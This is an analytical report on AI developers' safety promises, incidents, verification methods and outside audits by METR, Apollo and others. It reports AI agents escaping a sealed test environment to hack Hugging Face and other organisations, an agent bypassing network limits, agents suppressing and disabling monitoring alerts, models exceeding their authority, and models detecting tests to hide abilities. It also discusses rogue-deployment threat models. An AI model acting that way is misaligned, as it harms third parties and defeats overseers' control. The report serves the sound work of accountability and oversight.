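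If a company changed its promises only because it had learned more, one would expect some demanding promises to become stricter and others looser. In version 3.0, Anthropic added a category for sabotage by its own models and promised to try to match any rival with better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. Most of its other new duties are to write and publish things. It dropped its duties to stop, to build much stronger security, and to make a full case that it had reduced the risks of automated AI research to an acceptable level. This doesn't prove bad faith, but it suggests that Anthropic made the changes less because it had learned more than because it could not sustain the old promises while others did less, which is also part of the company's own explanation.

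Anthropic made at least one change to its policy without explaining it. According to Williams and Freund, it removed radiological and nuclear risks, as well as references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never made a formal category. They guess that Anthropic no longer thinks these risks are likely to cause a catastrophe.

| Company | What it promised | Outcome | Cost of keeping it |
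|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stronger safeguards once a model might help make weapons | Kept, May 2025 | Moderate |
| Anthropic | No use of its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance | Kept when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use | High: it lost the contract |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | To publish a safety framework | Kept | Low |
| xAI | To publish a safety framework | Kept about six months late | Low |
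| Google | To report on the safety of major new models | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Low |
| OpenAI | 20% of its 2023 computing power for alignment | Probably broken | High |
| Anthropic | To pause if safeguards were not ready | Openly revised, February 2026 | Possibly enormous |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | To pause at their own danger thresholds | Weakened in later versions | Possibly enormous |
| Anthropic | To cover radiological and nuclear risks | Quietly dropped | Unknown |
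| Meta | To publish a description of how its models should behave | Not done by June 2026 | Low |
| Google | To "aim to" tell governments of serious unmitigated dangers | Impossible to judge | Unknown |
| All five | Not to deploy a model above their Seoul thresholds | Impossible to judge | Possibly enormous |

Anthropic refused to let the American military use its model without restriction, and forfeited a Pentagon contract as a result. This is the clearest case of a company giving up money to keep its word, but it also shows how little a kept promise may cover. When reporters later pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on whether the military had used the model in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how it had been used. He maintained that such a use would not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

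### Stopping without having promised to

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models. As the Future of Life Institute points out, both companies attached heavy conditions. Several companies in several countries would have to stop at the same time, on terms everyone could verify, and neither company offered to stop first.

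On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had decided on its own to pause some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) bypassed network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for public release in October. According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

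These decisions were expensive in an industry where a lead can last only a few months, and no public promise clearly required them. They are evidence of good character only if an unscrupulous company would have acted differently in OpenAI's place. A company that cared only about money might well have paused in August too. It was publicly known that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers in July. A second attack could have brought lawsuits and new laws, and agents that ignore their limits endanger their owner too.

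The September pause is somewhat better evidence if a query to a chatbot prompted it, because outsiders would probably never have heard about the query. But the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November, so it seems to have lost only weeks of sales by shelving the earlier model, without lasting damage to its market position.

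### Owning up to incidents

It makes sense to judge a company's honesty separately from its competence. When a company admits that its models have done something dangerous, the admission is evidence of honesty, but the incident still counts against its competence. A company that discloses ten failures may be both more honest and less competent than one that discloses none.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days, ending on 13 July 2026. They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

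One day is quick, which counts in favor of OpenAI's honesty, but the company took a week to notice what hundreds of its own agents had done, which suggests its monitoring was poor. The admission is also weaker evidence of honesty because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had to consider that someone might trace it.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest break-in was in April, about three months before the disclosure. That delay counts against Anthropic's competence if it discovered the break-in only in July, or against its honesty if it had known since the spring. When a company learned of an incident matters more than when the incident happened, but outsiders usually have only the company's word for when it learned.

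California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. It is also unclear whether OpenAI knew of the alleged access at the time. If it did, it had a warning that its test environments did not fully contain its models, and if it found out only later, it lacked the monitoring to detect the problem when it happened.

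The companies had also promised very different things about reporting incidents. Before the attack, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. To its credit, it went beyond its own policy in July, but that policy gave no assurance that it would do so again. Anthropic had a written procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities within the legal deadlines. Meta had promised to update its published report on any model involved in a major incident. The institute found no commitment from xAI to notify governments.

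### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", given the flaws in the test environment. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

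The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests its models. It also alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. In AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta describes the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents".

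According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The office had subpoenaed the company in October, so OpenAI may not have volunteered the number. If it didn't, the disclosure is weaker evidence of the company's honesty than the July announcement.

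Bonta also draws on reports that OpenAI published voluntarily. In October, the company reported that agents inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both reports support the state's claim that the testing was dangerous. They are harder to reconcile with the state's complaint about a lack of transparency, though a company can be frank about some failures and misleading about others.

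OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions, and that it would continue to work with the attorney general. Anthropic's disclosures give some support to his claim that other laboratories have the same problem, but they do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

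The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Eighty violations would come to $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of this size, so the other remedies matter more. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations. If the case goes to trial, the state could obtain internal documents showing what OpenAI knew about its test environment before July and when it found out.

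## Which claims can be verified, and does verification end the need for trust?

Most outsiders cannot force a company to hand over its documents, though California might do so with OpenAI. They have to rely on what a developer publishes or agrees to show them, and how much they can verify from that depends on the kind of claim.

Suppose a developer claims that its new model scored 62% on a biology test, that staff followed the company's safety framework before releasing it, that the model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon, and that the company would stop training a later model if it could. With enough access, an outsider could confirm the score in days and perhaps confirm in months that staff followed the framework. No amount of access would prove that the model lacks the ability or that the company would stop, though it could make either claim more or less believable.

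### Scores, quantities and procedures

Anyone who has the questions, the marking rules and the same version of the model can repeat a test and check whether the score is about the same. But people usually draw broader conclusions from the score. *Validating Claims About AI*, Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. If a model scored 62% on a biology test, repeating the test could confirm that score, but it would not show that the model understands biology as well as a graduate student.

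Computing power can be measured, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) names it among the most promising routes to verification. But outsiders can't measure everything that a company can, such as how much computing power OpenAI has devoted to controlling advanced AI.

Claims about how a company trained a model are harder to check than a score. Training involves chance, so repeating it gives a different model. As *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out, no independent party can detect tampering by rebuilding a model and comparing the two. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that consumer-protection and privacy agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data, and that checking such disclosures through access to the model still faces large technical barriers.

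An assessor can check a claim that staff followed a procedure by reading the test logs, minutes and sign-offs, and by asking staff whether these records describe what happened. This evidence is weaker than a repeated test because the company wrote the records, but falsifying them takes several people, and any of them might disclose it.

A procedure may not work even if a developer follows it perfectly. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares this with buying a car, where the buyer wants to know that the factory followed good practice and how the car performs on the road. The paper calls for independent certificates for AI based on real-world results. These would help with common harms, but for a rare catastrophe there may be no results to look at until it is too late.

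### Claims that something is absent

Testing cannot prove that a model is unable to help a beginner make a weapon, though a single success would refute the claim. Testers can try only some prompts, with limited tools and a limited budget, and a more skilled or patient person may later succeed where they failed. For this reason, the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 worried about the model's small budget. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour, and that a test captures a system at only one moment, while the system keeps changing.

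Careful developers therefore say that they found no evidence of the ability. This is a claim about a procedure, so an assessor can verify it by checking what the developer did. But it can be true whether the search was thorough or superficial, so readers still have to judge how good the search was.

A claim that something is absent is easier to check when there are only so many places to look. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips says it has run no secret training. Those chips can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If reliable records account for 71 million, a hidden run can have used at most one million that month. That would rule out a run that needed ten million, provided the assessor knows about every chip, including any the company rents elsewhere. A claim that a model won't help with a weapon is harder to check, because nobody can list all the ways to ask.

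### Future conduct and motives

A developer's claim that it would stop training a dangerous model can't be tested until it is training one. An assessor can verify that someone has the authority to halt a training run and that staff have practised doing so, but not that the person would use that authority if a rival were a month behind.

Motives are even harder to verify, as Baier recognised when she gave up her expressibility test. Internal messages could show that an executive lied about a motive, but the absence of such messages would not show that the executive was sincere. A company that behaves well only to protect its reputation may also leave the same records as a principled one, for the reasons Kreps and Wilson gave.

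A developer can sometimes replace an uncheckable claim with a checkable one. For example, it could publish an agreement that gives an outside body the legal power to stop it, instead of just saying that it would stop. Outsiders could then read the terms, but they would still have to judge whether the outside body would use its power.

### How many published claims can outsiders check?

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury assessed whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. He scored each claim's reproducibility on a six-part rubric he devised. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what the evaluation depended on. Developers could remove the first two by writing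 more carefully.

The other 79% of claims could still be true. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and a different rubric or choice of documents could give a different figure. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the pass rate among all such claims could plausibly be from about 13% to 33%. The audit also excludes evidence that a developer showed an assessor in private, so a claim that METR had confirmed inside a company could still fail.

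*From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study by Mahule, rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a project that runs standard tests on many models. It found 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims, which matter most to the public, had the least evidence, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The smaller study's 21% counted "directly verifiable" claims rather than "well supported" ones, so the two figures don't show an improvement. Both studies found that most claims lacked enough public evidence.

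### From verifiable claims to whole companies

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) looked for ways to help AI developers make claims that others can check. Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe, who both worked on that paper, returned to the subject with *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). The newer paper argues that publishing more will not be enough, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them. It proposes that outside assessors see this material, verify the company's safety and security claims, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

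They also want assessors to examine whole companies, because a true finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An assessor may test a well-behaved public model while staff use a riskier one internally. The company may later give the tested model a new tool or relax a filter. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Or the company may protect its public service well but its model weights poorly, so a thief could run the model without safeguards.

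Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in what the assessor sees and how much it has to take on trust from the company.

| Level | Time and access | Example of what an outsider could conclude | What the assessor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of one system and turn some filters off; sees a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
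| 2. Moderate | Months; partial view of the models' inner workings; sample logs, records of computing power, past incidents, staff interviews | The assessor reproduced the company's own tests, and staff followed the release procedure this time | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised chips |
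| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, tests on the hardware, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying hard to cheat | Tricks that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

By January 2026, assessors had carried out early pilots at the first level, which the proposal recommends as a minimum for advanced AI. It recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth were not yet feasible, but the proposal suggests they might become so during 2027 if people started investing soon. It compares the fourth to verifying arms-control treaties.

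Greater access helps most to verify claims about procedures, and claims of absence where the assessor can account for everything. It helps less with claims about dangerous abilities. An assessor with more access can test the model without its safeguards, look for signs that it is hiding what it can do, and study its inner workings. A failure to find the ability is then more convincing, but the search is never complete. None of the proposal's example conclusions is about what the company will do next year. Under the proposal, findings are temporary and would lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change.

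### Proving which model gave an answer

The tested model may not be the one customers use. After the test, a company could swap in a cheaper model or change the tested model's weights, and customers would see only text either way. *Sable* (2026) expresses the claim that needs proof as y = F(W, x, r), where F is the exact calculation that produces the answer y from the model's weights W, the prompt x, and a random seed r that the server did not choose.

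A cryptographic proof can establish that the model serving the public is the one that was tested, without revealing its weights. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a method that can do this if the developer uses it for both testing and public service.

1. The developer computes a short code from the weights, called a commitment, and publishes it. It cannot feasibly find different weights that fit the same code.
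2. An assessor sends test prompts. The developer returns each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it, and the assessor publishes the results beside the code.
3. After release, a customer sends a prompt and also gets an answer with a proof. A model calculates in layers, each feeding the next, so the proof has a part for every layer and further codes that link one layer's output to the next layer's input.
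4. The customer's software checks every part against the published code and accepts the answer only if all of them pass.

The check can take less work than running the model, as a test devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds shows. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose a server returns C as the product A × B, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong, the two results match at most half the time. If the checker repeats the test 20 times with new random lists, the chance that a wrong C passes every time is less than one in a million.

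Freivalds's test requires the checker to see the matrices, so real systems need more complex mathematics to keep the weights secret. *NanoZK* puts the chance of accepting a false proof at about 3 in 10^37.

Producing the proof is the hard part. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one system needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), so that estimate is probably out of date.

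Another way to save work is to prove only a sample. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides the calculation of a model with 70 billion weights into 163 pieces, and proves two fixed pieces and three chosen at random from the rest. A company that replaced the whole model would almost certainly get caught, because nearly every piece would be wrong. If only one of the 161 other pieces is wrong, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or just under 2%. If the company made that same change in every answer, customers would need about 160 independent checks for a 95% chance of catching it.

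Secure hardware is another way to verify claims about a model. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer and assessor load the model, the test program and the questions into a sealed part of a computer chip, which runs the test and signs the result for a public registry. The prototype used Llama-3.1, one of Meta's models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes how customers might later check the system answering them against a certificate of the one an assessor tested. They would have to trust the chip's maker, whereas a cryptographic proof relies only on some mathematical assumptions.

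Nearly all these methods need the developer's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026) surveys defences for checking which model a service is running, and customers can use only one of them without help. They send the same prompts to the service and to a copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. With about ten answers per prompt, the typical chance of detecting a change was 77.4%. But the test requires a copy of the model's weights, which customers don't have for a closed model such as Claude. They can only compare the service with its own earlier answers, which might show that the model has changed since March but not whether the service was running the right model then.

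Even a perfect proof would leave most questions about safety open. It would show that the tested weights produced the answer, but not that the test was adequate. It would not cover filters or tools around the model unless the developer had included them in the commitment, and it would reveal nothing about the developer's other models. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that existing technical methods simplify complicated governance problems in ways that dishonest developers can exploit, and so lead people to trust the methods too much. For instance, a developer might advertise its models as "cryptographically verified" and let customers assume that somebody had verified their safety.

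### Where trust goes after a check

Verification makes trust unnecessary when anyone can inspect the evidence for a claim. Someone who disbelieves everything a developer says can still accept a valid proof that the committed weights produced an answer. The underlying mathematics could be flawed, but it cannot choose to betray anyone, so depending on it is reliance and not trust. Most customers could not follow the proof and would depend on others to notice a mistake, but a developer that wanted to cheat would have to hope that no competent person checked it.

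Few safety claims can be verified without trusting anyone. When METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, readers of its findings had to trust METR to be competent and report honestly. They also had to assume that its tests measured the right thing, and trust that Anthropic had shown METR everything that mattered.

Complete access can matter more than the assessor's skill. Suppose a developer has made 1,000 safety decisions and broken its own rules in 50 of them. An assessor who picks 50 records at random and reads them properly will miss every violation only about 7% of the time. If the developer picks the 50 records, it can easily leave out all the violations, so a clean result is almost no evidence that it followed its rules. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose random sampling of logs, comparison of public documents with private ones, and protected ways for staff to report what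 an assessor has not seen. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the assessor should count the refusal against it.

Technical systems can depend on people in the same way. *OVIG* (2026) is a scheme for checking that a company hired to train a model did the work properly. The company first records commitments to its work on a blockchain, a shared ledger it cannot alter afterwards. A committee then checks randomly chosen stretches of the training. This greatly reduces the need to trust the company, but *OVIG* lists other assumptions the scheme relies on, including that most of the committee is honest, that somebody has honestly set the limit for acceptable errors, and that the company keeps the evidence available.

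### Who checks the checkers?

Baier thought that no system of enforcement could remove the need for trust. In *Trust and Antitrust*, she observes that even people who cooperate under coercion must at least trust "the overseer with his whip to do his bit". In her Tanner Lectures, she considers tougher ways of policing legislators and remarks that "we might have to invigilate the invigilators". According to *Baier's Hume*, her argument is that either there must always be more enforcers to threaten the existing ones, or people must finally trust some enforcers to do their job without any such threat.

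*Trust, Distrust, and Feminist Theory* (1992) likewise concludes that surveillance, contracts and legal institutions cannot overcome the need for trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to accredit and discipline AI assessors, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. If governments adopted the proposal, the body could stop careless assessors from working, but the need for trust would remain because somebody would have to judge whether the body itself was careless.

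The argument shows that the need for trust never falls to zero, but some trust is riskier than others. A developer that reports on its own model gains directly if people believe a false reassurance. An assessor usually gains less, though this depends partly on who pays it. Relying on several assessors is safer still if they are unlikely to fail together.

Suppose when a model is dangerous, its developer would wrongly call it safe 20% of the time, and an outside assessor would miss the danger equally often. If three assessors work independently and any one can raise the alarm, all three will miss the danger only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the time, or 0.8%. So people who trust each assessor no more than they trust the developer can still have good reason to trust the three together.

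How many honest assessors are needed depends on the rules. The third level of assurance assumes that at least one assessor is honest and competent, and with the same figures, the chance of that is 99.2%. *OVIG* needs an honest majority, and the chance that at least two of the three do their job is about 90%. But if any one assessor can block a release, an assessor that is mistaken or wants to help a rival has a great deal of power. It may be better to let a single assessor demand a second look, but not decide the outcome.

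These figures depend on the assessors being independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer hides the crucial records from every assessor. The chance that all three miss the danger then rises from 0.8% to about 5.8%, and hiring ten more could not bring it below 5%. Assessors therefore need different sources of information as well as different employers, which is why the fourth level of assurance calls for whistleblower rewards and for teams with no shared dependencies.

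The American system of divided powers, which Baier admires, has a similar weakness. She notes that when voters remove a corrupt legislator, the people who bribed him can bribe his replacement. Replacing an assessor would achieve just as little if the developer could put the same pressure on the next one.

Checking the checkers also doesn't require an endless chain of higher authorities. An assessor can check the developer, a regulator can check a sample of the assessor's work, and staff or journalists can expose the regulator's failures. None of them has to be beyond suspicion, as long as they don't all benefit from the same lie and each has access to evidence the others don't control.

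## What have outside checks of AI developers found?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors see much more of their work than before, usually on terms that let the company limit what the public could read. One way to judge these checks is to compare the assessors' reports with what the companies were already saying about themselves.

### Reviews of what companies had written

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that it did not adequately support the rating. METR expected Anthropic to revise the text, so it published both its original review and an updated one that covered the planned changes.

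METR concluded that Anthropic had not made its case, not that the risk was high. Someone who read only the Risk Report would have seen a confident rating, without learning from METR's review that specialists who had studied the reasoning were not convinced.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and looked at each company as a whole instead of at a single model. It examined whether the AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people's knowledge or permission. None of the companies could veto the report, but each could remove information or withdraw without METR telling readers, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and left because it disliked the findings.

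### The pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to try out embedded evaluation, in which an outside assessor works inside the company with access close to an employee's. These two researchers had rather less access than that. CNA reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort and on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

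Outside checks found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which is meant to catch misbehavior by the company's own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word that those flaws are fixed.

The finding is easy to believe because OpenAI had little to gain from it. It also fits with the company's slowness to notice the Hugging Face attack. The pilot is weaker evidence about OpenAI's current monitoring, because the assessors examined the system as it was up to and including 21 July, and the company was already expanding it during their assessment.

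It is harder to tell how many flaws the assessors missed. Suppose two assessors search separately, one finds six flaws, the other finds five, and three of these are the same. The second assessor found half of the first one's six, which suggests that he finds about half of all flaws. Since he found five, there are probably about ten in total, of which the pair found eight. The true number is likely to be higher, because both assessors will tend to find the obvious flaws. If assessors published these counts, readers could estimate how many flaws were missed without learning how to exploit any of them.

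OpenAI received a full 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. OpenAI has good reason to hide the details of a gap in its monitoring, but not to hide that it has removed something. In some earlier evaluations the assessors could disclose redactions on their own, but here they could not, so readers can't tell whether the summary is complete. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future.

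### The pace of research at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how fast Anthropic's research was moving and how much AI was speeding it up. If research accelerates sharply, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying it had "unprecedented access to internal data". According to extracts from METR's report that Mowshowitz published, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

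The report came out on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Some of the evidence came from an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

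These figures cover the overall pace, whatever caused it. METR separately attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

AI's share of the acceleration is easy to confuse with the factor by which AI has raised the pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, the acceleration is 1. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration and the causes simply add up, the pace without AI's extra help would have been 1.2. AI has then raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. Using METR's wider range for the overall pace, the factor could be from about 1.2 to 2.1.

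The distinction matters because the threshold in Anthropic's safety framework is whether using AI has doubled the pace of its research. If AI's share is 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI's part alone amounted to a doubling. On these figures, Anthropic's overall pace could have doubled while the company remained below the threshold, as it claimed to be in its November system card for Mythos 5.2.

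But METR also found that its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI use causing a doubling. Its baseline includes months when AI was already helping researchers somewhat, so a comparison with research done without AI would give a higher factor. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that from her reading of the report and the framework, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

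Anthropic had published figures of its own before METR's report appeared, including one in its September system card for another model, Claude Opus 5.5.

| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Opus 5.5 system card, September, as Mowshowitz reports it | A "speedup"; he doesn't specify whether overall or due to AI |
| 1.7 times | System card for Haiku 5.5, a later model | Growth of the test index, without the newest unreleased models |
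| 1.9 times | METR | Growth of the same index, including those models |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgement | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks |
| About 80% | METR's estimate | Share of the acceleration due to AI |
| Up to 12 times | Informal staff polls | How much faster staff thought the latest model let them work |

The September figure doesn't contradict METR's under either interpretation. If it describes the overall pace, it equals the lower end of METR's confidence interval. If it describes AI's contribution alone, it is compatible with the factor of 1.7 calculated above. A reader of the September card would already have known that something substantial was happening.

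METR reported several things that such a reader could not have known. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Including the newest models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, an increase that anyone who tested only Anthropic's public models would have missed. METR also compared the public version of the August Risk Report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

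That conclusion is the clearest case in 2026 of an outside check correcting the impression a company had given. Every sentence in the Risk Report could have been true, so an outsider who checked each one might have found nothing wrong. METR could see the problem because it was able to compare the report with the private version.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. An assessor that changes its mind after seeing the evidence is more convincing than one that finds what it expected. But Anthropic supplied nearly all the evidence, including the index itself, and decided what METR could see. METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered them with little thought and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

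The finding was also less damaging to Anthropic than it may look, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. A finding that its safeguards didn't work would have been a harder test of its willingness to let METR publish.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that this evidence had been removed and that its findings depended on it. It warned that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

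Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from rivals, but not from everyone. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, which would let someone else examine METR's reasoning without making the report public.

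The redactions matter most for METR's view of the future. METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months. But it said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so readers cannot tell whether METR's doubts were small or large. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace and of where it stood against its safety framework. That would show whether Anthropic agreed with METR, but readers would still lack the redacted evidence unless Anthropic included it.

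### Desks inside the company

In a 12 September essay urging AI companies to slow down, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading developers, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". METR had already begun the work for its report on the pace of research, so the report did not result from these pledges.

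Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or rivals, so it would show this material to assessors and let them report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic invited METR and no law obliges it to let them stay, whereas a bank cannot send its inspectors away.

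These terms came partly from bargaining. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in its talks. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any limits and redactions.

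Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and assessors in the lowest do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had wanted an outside opinion on a related subject. Anthropic could block publication even if SecureBio found the chapter badly wrong. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

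On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It promised them "deep access" to some of the resources its own researchers use, according to the post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

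METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a further METR assessment of its monitoring, which might show whether the fixes made after the summer pilot are effective.

Apollo has published its terms in some detail, and they differ from METR's at Anthropic in ways that affect what the public may learn.

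| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models try to subvert control and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
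| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues | Those OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

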